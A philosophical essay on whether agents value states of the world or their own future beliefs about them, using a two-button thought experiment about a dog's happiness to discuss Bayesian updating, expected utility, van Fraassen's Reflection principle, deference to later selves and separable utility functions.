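# Valuing the World and Valuing One's Future Beliefs About It

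## The two-button case and the terms it needs

A parent wants a child to arrive safely, and also wants to spend the evening believing that the child has arrived. The same event usually satisfies both wants, because the child arrives and telephones, but the first want is about the child and the second is about the parent's own belief. A world-directed preference is a preference about what is the case, whatever the agent (anything that deliberates and acts, usually a person) comes to believe. A belief-directed preference is a preference about what the agent will believe, whether or not it is true. Philosophers and economists disagree about how far anyone can separate the two, either in thought or by watching what people do.

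Stories about people with false beliefs are common in the philosophy of well-being. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, lists several: the deceived spouse whose happiness depends on belief in her partner, the man whose supposed friends secretly despise him, and the woman who dies falsely believing that her important project succeeded. The best known is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which stimulates the brain so that its user can seem to have any experience. Hawkins reports that most philosophers take such examples to establish that how well a life goes depends on more than mental states. That claim is about what is good for a person, which is separate from what the person prefers, because people can want things that do them no good.

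### The case

In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that researchers who hope to build machines that care about real objects should study how humans come to care about them. On 4 August 2022, a commenter using the name bideup raised a compact version of the problem about preference by asking whether a person's values attach to real objects, such as dogs, or to the person's present mental representations of those objects.

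bideup then anticipated the natural test. Imagine two buttons. Button A makes a dog sad and leaves you believing that it is happy. Button B makes the dog happy and leaves you believing that it is sad. Most people who care about the dog would say that they would press B, and the press seems to show that they value the dog's happiness above their own picture of it.

Let X = 1 if the dog is happy and X = 0 if it is sad. You know what both buttons do. Button A makes the dog sad (X = 0) but leaves you 95% confident that it is happy, so your later estimate of X is 0.95. Button B makes the dog happy (X = 1) but leaves you with a later estimate of 0.05. E0[X] is your forecast of X when you choose, and E1[X] is your estimate of X after the button has taken effect. E0[E1[X]] is your forecast, when you choose, of that later estimate.

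| Option | Present forecast of the outcome, E0[X] | Forecast of the later estimate, E0[E1[X]] |
|---|---|---|
| Button A | 0 | 0.95 |
| Button B | 1 | 0.05 |
| Advantage of B over A | +1 | −0.90 |

Anyone who goes by the first column presses B, and anyone who goes by the second presses A. Either button leaves you wrong by the same amount, 0.95, so simply wanting accurate beliefs gives you no reason to prefer one over the other.

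bideup's claim concerns what a press of B proves. It shows, on this account, that you rank your present estimate of the dog's future happiness above your present estimate of your future estimate of the dog's happiness. Both numbers in the contest carry the outer subscript 0. The dog's actual mood after the press has not yet come about, and neither has your later belief, so neither can itself take part in the decision. From this bideup moved to the suggestion that every decision optimises the chooser's current representation of the world, while leaving open whether this differs from valuing real things, and one reply held that it does not.

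### Credence, updating and expectation

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1, so someone with credence 0.95 that the dog is happy has credence 0.05 that it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that decision theorists often read probability in this personal way, but can also read it as objective chance or as the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. The later estimate in the two-button case has to be read in the personal way, because button A leaves the agent confident of something false.

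Bayesian updating is the standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence. It uses conditional probability. The probability of H given E is the probability that H and E are both true, divided by the probability of E. An agent that learns E and nothing else sets its new credence in H to its previous credence in H given E.

Suppose you begin with credence 0.5 that the dog is happy. You think a happy dog would wag its tail with probability 0.8 and a sad one with probability 0.2. Your credence that the dog is happy and wagging is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and your credence that it is sad and wagging is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so your total credence that it is wagging is 0.5. If you see the tail wag, your credence that the dog is happy should rise to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the tail stays still, your credence should fall to 0.2, by the same calculation.

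Neither button gives you honest evidence of the dog's mood. Button A has to produce the estimate of 0.95 by some means that doesn't depend on that mood, perhaps a forged report or a direct change to your brain. It must also make you forget or distrust what you knew about the button, because if you remembered pressing A and understood what it does, you would not think the dog was happy. An agent that expects to learn only from honest evidence will ordinarily find that its two forecasts agree, so the gap in the table comes from the tampering.

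An expectation is an average in which each possible value counts in proportion to its probability. X has only two possible values, so its expectation is simple:

E[X] = 1 × P(happy) + 0 × P(sad) = P(happy)

The expectation of X therefore equals the agent's credence that the dog is happy, so a single figure such as 0.95 can serve as both. The subscript marks when the agent holds the credence. At time 0 the agent may be unsure what its credence will be at time 1, in which case it can take an expectation over the possibilities. Suppose you think button A has a one in ten chance of failing to deceive you, and that your later estimate will be 0.95 if it works and 0.05 if it fails. Your forecast of that estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Your forecast of the outcome stays at 0, because the dog is sad whether or not the deception works.

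Both forecasts depend on which button you press, so a fuller notation would be E0[X | A] and E0[X | B]. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret "given that I press A" when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, while causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause. Here the press causes both the dog's mood and the later belief, so both theories give the same entries in the table.

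### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Expected utility theory is the view that an agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered in any weather, which has utility 5. Without it, the walker is either wet (utility 0) or dry and unburdened (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker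 should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are in the same order, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The theory's recommendation therefore depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order.

Those distances come from preferences over gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can adjust the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until it seems to the traveller exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok has utility 3/4 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and utility 4 if we set them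 at 1 and 5. Both scales represent the same preferences, because the zero point and the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature.

Both kinds of dog lover maximize expected utility. If an agent's utility is X, button A has expected utility 0 and button B has 1, so the agent presses B. If its utility is its later estimate of X, A has 0.95 and B has 0.05, so the agent presses A. The two agents can have the same credences at time 0 and both calculate correctly, but they differ in what they count as success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four challenges to expected utility theory, but attitudes to risk don't explain the difference here. Each button's effect is certain in the original case, so a cautious agent and a bold one with the same aims would press the same button.

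The word "utility" can cause confusion here because it has an older sense. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used it to mean pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists typically use it for a measure of preference, and the preferences need not be selfish. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, distinguish the two senses and define an outcome's utility as the extent to which the agent wants it to obtain. On that definition, a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save comrades may be maximising expected utility. Psychological hedonists think people are ultimately motivated only by their own pleasure and pain, so they would describe the soldier's motive differently. Their view is a claim about human psychology that the definition of utility neither includes nor rules out.

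If utility meant pleasure, as it does in the older sense, A would be the rational choice for almost everyone who is fond of dogs. The pleasure you take in the dog's condition after the press depends on what you then believe about it, and after pressing A you believe that the dog is happy. People who insisted on pressing B would therefore be making an error. Under the modern sense, they make no error when they press B because they want the dog to be happy, even though they expect to feel bad about its condition afterwards.

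### What the case leaves open

The two preferences may not differ in meaning if wanting the dog to be happy is really a way of wanting something about oneself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln, while arguing that everyone acts from self-interest, stops to save some piglets from drowning and explains that he did it for his own peace of mind. If that were all he wanted, a button that left the piglets in the water and convinced him they were safe would have worked just as well. The same article cites Bernard Williams, who distinguished wanting one's desire to be satisfied from wanting one's own satisfaction. A person's desire that the dog be happy is satisfied if the dog is happy, even if the person never finds out.

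Williams's distinction clears up an ambiguity, but it does not settle what Lincoln ultimately wanted. Joseph Butler argued in the eighteenth century that the pleasure of getting a thing presupposes a desire for the thing itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson reply that this desire may itself serve a deeper desire for pleasure. bideup's challenge differs from the egoist's, since a present estimate of the dog's mood is not a benefit to anyone, but both cast doubt on the idea that a desire is for something outside the mind of the person who has it.

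Whether choices can show the difference depends on what a preference is. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces philosophers' interest in the field to two concerns, how one ought to act and what action reveals about the actor's mental states. The button test belongs to the second. According to revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. On this view, a person who would press B prefers B to A, and there is no further attitude to uncover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. In that case, pressing B is evidence about a state of mind but doesn't settle which one, since the person may care only about the dog or may also want the comforting belief, but want it less.

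The last question is what a utility function must contain to express the difference. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that the outcomes in a decision problem must settle everything the agent cares about. The notes give the example of Emily, who is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less arbitrarily, and then turns down an offer of £1 to swap it for the blue one. Her choices are inconsistent if utility attaches only to mugs, but consistent if it can also attach to giving up something she already owns.

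Button A leads to a sad dog that the agent thinks is happy, and button B leads to a happy dog that the agent thinks is sad. If utility depends only on X, there are two cases to evaluate, a happy dog and a sad one, and an agent who knowingly presses A to enjoy the belief will look confused about its own interests. Adding the later belief gives four cases even in the simplest version, since the dog may be happy or sad and the agent may believe either. An agent that cares about both the dog and the belief needs a utility for each of the four combinations, and it is an open question whether those utilities always divide into one part for the dog and another for the belief.

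## When a forecast differs from the forecast of a later forecast

The gap between the two forecasts in the two-button table depends on what the buttons do to the agent's memory, beliefs or reasoning. If an agent expects to receive true evidence and use it properly, its current credence equals the credence it expects to hold later, on average.

### Why the two forecasts normally agree

Suppose your credence that a dog is happy is 0.6, and you are about to hear from a neighbour who has seen it. The neighbour is right 80% of the time, whether the dog is happy or sad. You will hear "happy" if the dog is happy and the neighbour is right (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48), or if the dog is sad and the neighbour is wrong (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08).

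| Report | Probability of the report | Probability that the dog is happy and you hear this report | Your credence afterwards that the dog is happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy" | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.857 |
| "Sad" | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.273 |

Your forecast of your later credence is the average of the two possible later credences, weighted by how likely each report is. That comes to 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6, which equals your current credence.

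The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Each later credence is a joint probability divided by the probability of the report. Weighting by the probability of the report cancels the division, and the joint probabilities add up to the prior. Writing s for the possible reports and P0 for your present credences:

E0[E1[X]] = sum over s of P0(s) × P0(X = 1 | s) = sum over s of P0(X = 1 and s) = P0(X = 1) = E0[X]

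Either report will move your forecast away from 0.6, but by the law of iterated expectations, you cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

The law also holds for each act a that you might perform:

E0[E1[X] | a] = E0[X | a]

This version requires your later credence to be P0(X = 1 | a and s). You must still know that you performed a and update by Bayes' rule, and the evidence s must be true. If you expect any of these conditions to fail, the two forecasts can differ.

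### What has to go wrong after the press

Neither button can mislead you if you remember pressing it and know what it does. After you press B, a sad-looking photograph of the dog won't change your mind, because you assigned zero probability to the dog being sad after B. bideup's case therefore leaves out a step between the press and the false belief, which could be filled in several ways.

| What happens after the press | Later estimate forecast for A | Later estimate forecast for B |
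|---|---|---|
| You remember the press and update correctly | 0 | 1 |
| You forget which button you pressed and learn nothing else | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| You forget the whole episode and receive a forged report | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The button tries to set your belief directly, and succeeds nine times in ten | 0.855 | 0.145 |
| You remember the press, but give a forged report as much weight as your memory | 0.475 | 0.525 |

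Forgetting alone leaves you equally confident that the dog is happy whichever button you press. The second row assumes that you later think you were equally likely to have pressed either button, but if you know that you are the sort of person who presses B, you might be 90% confident that the dog is happy after either press. To reproduce the original story, forgetting must be combined with something that differs between the buttons. In the third row, you start again from a credence of 0.5 and take the forged report to be right 95% of the time. Your later self reasons correctly from the information it still has, but reaches the wrong conclusion because it has forgotten the one fact that mattered.

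Direct alteration needs no report. In the fourth row, a failed attempt leaves you knowing the truth, so the forecast for A is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855. In the last row, you update incorrectly, and your later estimate falls halfway between the one implied by your memory and the one implied by the report. This is a serious error, but B still leaves you with the higher estimate. The order reverses only if you give the report more than about 53% of the weight. Someone who cared only about the later estimate would be indifferent in the second row and would press B in the last, so the conflict between the dog and the belief depends on how the deception works.

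An agent can depart from the law without making a mistake. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, the economists Noor and Yang (2026) describe an agent that gives only partial weight to the stated account of a signal's source and the rest to some other account. Such an agent can appear to misuse the evidence when it is updating correctly given its own view of the source.

In a two-state version of their formula, your later self will think it equally likely that the neighbour is right 80% of the time and that the neighbour guesses at random. It will therefore treat the reports as 65% reliable, and its credence will be 0.736 after "happy" and 0.447 after "sad". If today you are sure the neighbour is right 80% of the time, you expect those reports with probabilities 0.56 and 0.44, and your forecast of the later estimate is 0.609. If you share the doubt today, the probabilities are 0.53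 and 0.47, and the forecast is again 0.6. The small gap in the first calculation arises because your present and later selves disagree about the neighbour, and either of them might be right.

### Reflection and the argument from betting

In a 1984 paper called "Belief and the Will", the philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned the agreement between forecasts into a requirement on belief. Reflection is the principle that your present credence should equal your expectation of your future credence. Van Fraassen's own formulation is stronger. If H is any claim and P1 stands for your later credences, then for every number r:

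P0(H | P1(H) = r) = r

Supposing you will later be 70% confident of H, you should be 70% confident of it now. Averaging over the possible values of your future confidence gives a weaker version, that your current confidence should equal the expected value of your future confidence.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent's own credences count as fair, but which together guarantee a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the bets in general form, and they are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose you think there is an even chance that someone will slip you a drug tonight, and that the drug would make you 99% confident that the dog is happy. You also think that the drug has nothing to do with the dog, so your present credence that it is happy is 0.6 either way. A bookmaker can then offer you three bets:

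- Today you sell, for 60p, a ticket that pays £1 if the dog is happy. The sale stands only if the drug takes effect.
- Today you also bet on the drug, winning 19.5p if it takes effect and losing 19.5p if it doesn't.
- If the drug takes effect, you buy the ticket back tomorrow for 99p, which by then seems a fair price.

If the drug works, you lose 39p on the ticket and win 19.5p on the side bet. If it doesn't, you lose 19.5p on the side bet, so you are 19.5p down either way. In general, if n is your present credence in H on the supposition that your later credence will be r, and d is the probability that it will be r, the bookmaker can take d × |r − n| from you for each £1 ticket. Reflection requires that r = n, in which case the bookmaker gets nothing.

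The argument is uncomfortable because much else rests on similar arguments. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) credits David Lewis with proving that, in certain learning situations, an agent who updates by any non-Bayesian rule is open to a series of bets of this kind. Anyone who accepts Lewis's argument seems committed to accepting van Fraassen's, but philosophers soon found cases in which Reflection gives terrible advice.

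David Christensen imagined LSQ, a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you will take LSQ, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now that you can fly. William Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti, and you know you will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that you eat spaghetti one night in ten. Your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, but you would be foolish to adopt that credence while you are eating it.

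In Frank Arntzenius's example, monks toss a coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, the monks replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains when you arrive. Suppose you go by the mountains and can see that you are there. When you arrive, you will be only 50% confident that you came this way, even though the monks never altered your memory, because you know you would have the same memories if you had come by sea. The two buttons could work in the same way. If pressing A plants a false memory of pressing B, then someone who pressed B and knows what A does can't rely on remembering it.

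In a later reply, van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would make him lose his judgment. He also offered a more general treatment that does not rely on Dutch books. The betting argument remained in dispute, and van Fraassen (2023), in *Reflection and conditionalization*, responded to work by Michael Rescorla that weakens both the notion of a sure loss and the assumption that agents have full access to their own credences.

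### Correcting for expected error

Christensen's own answer was that bets made at different times don't show anything wrong with a person's beliefs. On this view, a person who believes one thing today and its opposite tomorrow is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Briggs objects that people could not plan or reason over time if their earlier and later beliefs were as independent as those of strangers.

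Briggs keeps Reflection but restricts it to agents who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and that the evidence they update on will be true. This Qualified Reflection follows from the laws of probability, given some idealising assumptions, including that agents know their own present credences and that the possible bodies of evidence exclude one another. It doesn't apply to the drug and memory cases. It also doesn't apply to most people, because hardly anyone is certain that they will reason well in future.

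For everyone else, Briggs proposes Distorted Reflection:

P0(H | P1(H) = r) = r − D_r

D_r is the amount by which you expect a later credence of r to exceed what your evidence will then support. Suppose you are 90% certain that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and that otherwise he is guessing. You also know that he will make you certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, the chance of heads is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, where the 0.05 covers a lucky guess. Your later credence of 1 will be too high by 0.05, so supposing that you will be certain of heads should raise your credence only to 0.95. With LSQ, D_r is normally 0.99 minus your present credence that you can fly, so learning that you will believe you can fly should not change your credence.

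For button A, the later credence is 0.95 and the supported credence is 0, so D_r is 0.95. For button B, D_r is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95. The average of D_r over all the later credences you might have equals E0[E1[X]] − E0[X]. Distorted Reflection is a theorem of probability, so no coherent agent can violate it. You can't use it to find out how you will go wrong, but if you already have expectations about your future errors, you can use it to correct for them.

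Briggs also explains why the Dutch book for Reflection is less damning than it looks. If the drug never arrives, you have made only the first two bets and lost 19.5p. But those bets would have made a profit if you had taken the drug and the dog had been sad, so your credences did not guarantee a loss. By contrast, someone whose credences break the laws of probability makes bets that lose in every possible situation. Briggs calls your condition self-doubt. You suspect that you will reason badly, and the suspicion is reasonable given what you know about the drug.

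### When a later self deserves trust

Equal forecasts turn out to be a poor test of whether to trust a later self. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) studies deference to "experts", a term that here includes better-informed people and the opinions you will have after some change of mind. The paper starts from the idea that an expert can be modest, which means less than certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. A modest later self would be unsure of its own credences, so Reflection cannot apply to it. When you suppose that your later self has particular credences, you become certain, on that supposition, that it has them. Reflection then requires your later self to be certain of this too, which a modest self is not.

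One popular repair is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning which opinions are the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues object that someone could follow this rule while deferring to an expert whose actual opinions always pointed the wrong way. They propose instead that you defer to an expert when you would rather have any decision made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust, which for a later self is:

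E0[Y | E1[Y] ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity Y and every threshold t

If you suppose that your later estimate of something will be at least t, your present estimate of it should also be at least t. This requirement allows for the possibility that your later estimate is too cautious.

Two of their examples, retold with the dog, show how far trust and equal forecasts can diverge. Your present credence that the dog is happy is 0.5 in both.

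| Later credence if the dog is happy | Later credence if the dog is sad | Forecast of the later estimate | Should you let your later self decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | No |

In the first row, the forecasts differ, but your later self is closer to the truth than you are whichever mood the dog is in. In the second, the forecasts match, but your later self would lose every even-odds bet on the dog's mood. A later self can also deserve trust on some subjects and not on others. The LessWrong post *local trust* describes a forecaster, Alice, who is overconfident when she reports 75%. You would not adopt her number, but you could still do better by letting her make a particular choice for you.

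All of this assumes agents with unlimited powers of reasoning. The laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth, so an agent who obeys them must be certain whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Real reasoners often change their minds because they have thought for longer, without new evidence from the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and four co-authors, 2016) extends the idea of self-trust to such reasoners. A logical inductor is a computer program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. Its defining property resembles immunity to Dutch books. If its probabilities are treated as market prices, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

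This property implies an approximate law of iterated expectations. For any efficiently generated sequence of quantities, as n grows, the inductor's estimate on day n comes to match its day-n estimate of what its estimate will be on a chosen later day. This holds roughly because a trader could profit from any predictable drift in the prices.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that this match can hold even if an inductor completely distrusts its later self. It could give a statement probability 0.5 while expecting its later self to work out the answer and then believe the opposite. They therefore prove a separate self-trust theorem. Roughly, if an inductor learns that it will later give a statement a probability above p, it gives the statement at least p now.

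The "roughly" matters because some sentences refer to the inductor's own beliefs. One example is "my later probability for this sentence will be below p". If a good reasoner learns that its later probability will be above p, it should conclude that the sentence is false and give it a probability near 0, well below p. The theorem avoids this problem by giving the present inductor only limited-precision information about its later probabilities. The theorem also holds only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may be slow. It applies to a program that keeps running as written, not to an agent about to press a button that rewrites its beliefs.

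### Two ways of preferring the present forecast

bideup's description of pressing B, as ranking one present estimate above another, has an epistemic reading and an evaluative one. You might trust the present estimate more as a guide to how the dog will be. Or you might care more about the dog than about what you will come to believe. Most people who press B do both, but either is possible without the other.

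A woman about to spend a long time in hospital has sent her dog to live with a relative. Her credence that the dog will be happy there is 0.1. A friend offers to write her cheerful letters whatever happens, and a sedative will make her forget the arrangement. She expects the letters to raise her later estimate to 0.9. She has no doubt that 0.1 is the better guide to the dog's future, but she accepts the offer because she wants the comfort. She therefore prefers her present forecast epistemically but not evaluatively.

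A man whose dog may be ill cares only about whether it will be well in a month, and would give up any amount of reassurance for that. His credence is 0.6 that it will recover untreated, and treatment would give it a 0.7 chance whether or not it would have recovered untreated. A scan can tell him whether it would recover untreated, with the same 80% reliability as the neighbour's report. If he decides now, he should treat the dog. If he waits for the scan, he will leave the dog alone after a good result, when its chance of being well is 0.857, and treat it after a bad one. The dog's overall chance of being well is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.7 = 0.788. He waits because he trusts his later estimate more than his present one, so he has the evaluative preference without the epistemic one.

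The man would make the same choice if he cared only about being confident later. He expects to learn honestly and to remember what he did, so the two forecasts are equal for every option: 0.6 for leaving the dog alone, 0.7 for treating it now and 0.788 for waiting.

The epistemic reading can even reverse which button a dog lover presses. Suppose you know that pressing A will leave you 95% confident that the dog is happy and pressing B will leave you 5% confident, but you are no longer sure what the buttons do to the dog. You also believe that your later confidence will come from a vet's careful examination, with no tampering. If you trust that later self, you should now forecast a 95% chance that the dog is happy given A and a 5% chance given B. Someone who cares only about the dog will then press A, which is also what a person seeking comfort would press in the original case. Anyone inferring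 preferences from the choice therefore also needs to know how far the chooser trusts the later belief.

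## Preferences over facts, over beliefs and over the match between them

The table gives four agents' utilities for each combination of the dog's mood and the agent's later belief about it. One agent cares only about the dog's mood, one only about its own later belief, one about both, and one only about whether its belief is true. Suppose for now that each agent will end up fully believing either that the dog is happy or that it is sad.

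| Combination | Cares about the dog | Cares about the belief | Cares about both | Cares about being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog happy, believed happy | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Dog happy, believed sad (button B) | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Dog sad, believed happy (button A) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Dog sad, believed sad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent that cares about both gets 7 from the dog's happiness and 3 from the happy belief, so it presses B. The truth-lover in the last column gains nothing from either button, because both leave it with a false belief. Its preference is relational, meaning that it concerns whether belief matches fact. To tell whether this agent has what it wants, you would need to know both the dog's mood and what the agent believes about it.

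### Separability and the lottery test

A utility function over facts and beliefs is separable if it is the sum of one part that depends only on the facts and another that depends only on the beliefs. If x is the dog's mood and b is the later belief, there must be functions f and g such that, for every combination:

U(x, b) = f(x) + g(b)

Switching from believing the dog is sad to believing it is happy must then add the same amount of utility whatever the dog's actual mood. For the agent that cares about both, the switch always adds 3. For the truth-lover, it adds 1 if the dog is happy and subtracts 1 if the dog is sad, so no choice of f and g will work.

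Two gambles bring out the difference. In one, a coin decides whether the dog will be happy or sad, and you will believe the truth either way. In the other, a coin decides which of the two buttons someone presses for you. Both gambles give the dog an even chance of being happy and give you an even chance of believing that it is. They differ only in how they pair the moods with the beliefs, and a separable agent doesn't care about the pairing:

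½[f(happy) + g(happy)] + ½[f(sad) + g(sad)] = ½[f(happy) + g(sad)] + ½[f(sad) + g(happy)]

The agent that cares about both expects 5 from either gamble. The truth-lover expects 1 from the matching gamble and 0 from the mismatching one, so it fails the test. If there are only two moods and two beliefs, any agent that maximizes expected utility and is indifferent between the gambles has a separable utility function.

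When beliefs come in degrees, a separable agent must pass the test for every pair of degrees. The belief part can still be curved, so that the first signs of good news matter more than the last. A truth-lover with degrees of belief might lose the square of its error:

U(x, b) = −(x − b)² = −x² + 2xb − b²

Here x is 1 if the dog is happy and 0 if it is sad, and b is the later credence that it is happy. The outer terms each depend on only one of these variables, but the middle term multiplies them, so it can't be written as a function of x plus a function of b.

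### A weaker kind of independence

An agent can fail the lottery test without wanting the dog to be sad. For example, a woman might assign the four combinations in the table utilities of 10, 7, 1 and 0, in that order. She prefers a happy dog whatever she will believe, and she prefers to believe the dog is happy whatever its mood. But that belief adds 3 to her utility when it is true and only 1 when it is false, so she prefers the matching gamble, which has an expected utility of 5 rather than 4.

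She meets a weaker condition than separability: her ranking on each factor doesn't depend on the other. The truth-lover fails even this, because which belief a truth-lover prefers depends on the dog's mood. An example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also meets the weaker condition without being separable, though the notes use it for another purpose. Someone wants to be free of pain and to be admired. Being admired and pain-free has utility 5, being neither admired nor in pain has 0, being admired and in pain has 1, and being in pain without admiration has −5. This person always prefers to be admired, but admiration adds 6 when they are in pain and 5 when they aren't.

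The weaker condition is enough for many everyday decisions. The book chapter *Separability* explains that people can evaluate only part of an option's consequences if this ranks the options in the same order as evaluating all of them. Suppose you are choosing between two kennels and will hear the same report from either. If you meet the weaker condition, you can ignore the report and ask where the dog would be happier. A truth-lover has to know what the report will say before it can tell which kennel it prefers.

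The order of the four combinations can't show whether an agent's preferences are separable. Squaring the utilities 10, 7, 3 and 0 gives 100, 49, 9 and 0, which are in the same order, but the matching gamble is now worth 50 and the other 29. Some axiomatic models of belief-based utility assume separability, which restricts preferences over gambles in a way that a ranking of sure outcomes does not.

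Failing the test doesn't always mean that someone loves truth, either. A man with utilities of 10, 8, 6 and 0 prefers the mismatching gamble, by 7 to 5. He dreads getting neither of the things he wants, and this gamble guarantees him one of them. He can prefer it without any wish to be wrong.

The test also assumes expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lara Buchak's alternative, in which agents can give extra weight to the worse possibilities in a gamble. Suppose the agent that cares about both gives a half chance of doing better than the worst result a weight of only ¼. It then values the matching gamble at 0 + ¼ × 10 = 2.5 and the mismatching one at 3 + ¼ × 4 = 4. It fails the test because of its attitude to risk, even though its utilities are separable.

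### What an outcome can contain

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem about expected utility in 1944. In their theory, an agent has preferences over lotteries, which assign stated probabilities to a set of outcomes. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and two further axioms restrict how they depend on probabilities. One of these, Independence, requires that an agent who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

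The axioms don't restrict what the outcomes can be. "The dog is happy and I will believe it is sad" can be an outcome, and all four agents in the table satisfy the theory. Their utilities depend on belief only because the outcomes include a later belief. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List 2013) describes the standard view, on which preferences over fully specified outcomes do not change with the agent's beliefs. The agent that cares about both fits this description, since it gives false comfort a utility of 3 however likely it now thinks false comfort is.

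Leonard Savage's 1954 theory does not use stated probabilities. Its options are acts, and each act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The agent has beliefs about the states and desires about the outcomes. The theory assumes that an outcome is equally desirable whichever state it occurs in, so if an agent cares about its later belief, the outcome has to include that belief.

Savage's probabilities apply only to states, which the agent can't influence. Your later estimate of the dog's mood depends on which button you press, so the theory gives you no credence about it until you specify an act. In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Elliott argues that people can have credences about the acts they are considering and about what depends on those acts. Elliott thinks this creates difficulties for philosophers who use Savage's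 framework to explain credences in terms of preferences.

### The trouble with constant acts

Savage's proof also requires acts that nobody could perform. For every outcome, there must be a constant act that produces it in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, show how strange this is with Savage's own example of a man making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. One possible outcome is a good six-egg omelet, so there must be an act that produces one even when the sixth egg is rotten.

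Outcomes that pair a fact with a belief have the same problem. Suppose the dog is already at a kennel and the states are its possible moods. The constant act for "the dog is happy and I believe it is sad" would have to produce a happy dog in the state where the dog is sad. You can avoid this by choosing states that don't determine the dog's mood, such as different kinds of weather on the day of the button press. bideup's buttons are then constant acts, since each has the same result whatever the weather.

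But the buttons work only by tampering with your memory or your reasoning. If you object to that, the description of the outcome has to include the tampering, so an honest mistake about the dog and an implanted mistake are different outcomes. To take the constant act for the honest mistake, you would have to choose it knowingly, remember it, reason well and still be wrong about the dog.

Gaifman and Liu show that a theory of Savage's kind can work with far fewer constant acts. For problems with finitely many events, acts and outcomes, it needs only two, as long as the agent prefers one to the other. These two acts are the ends of a utility scale. For the agent that cares about both, the ends can be a happy dog and a sad dog, each with a true belief, so neither requires deception. This agent values button B as much as a 70% chance of the better end and a 30% chance of the worse, so B has utility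 0.7. Button A has utility 0.3. These ends don't work for the truth-lover, because it is indifferent between them. One end of its scale has to be a false belief, which again requires tampering.

Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 avoids constant acts altogether. Beliefs and desires both apply to propositions, and an act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. "The dog is happy and I will believe it is sad" is a proposition like any other. The desirability of a broader proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities if it is true:

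Des(happy) = Des(happy, believed happy) × P(believed happy | happy) + Des(happy, believed sad) × P(believed sad | happy)

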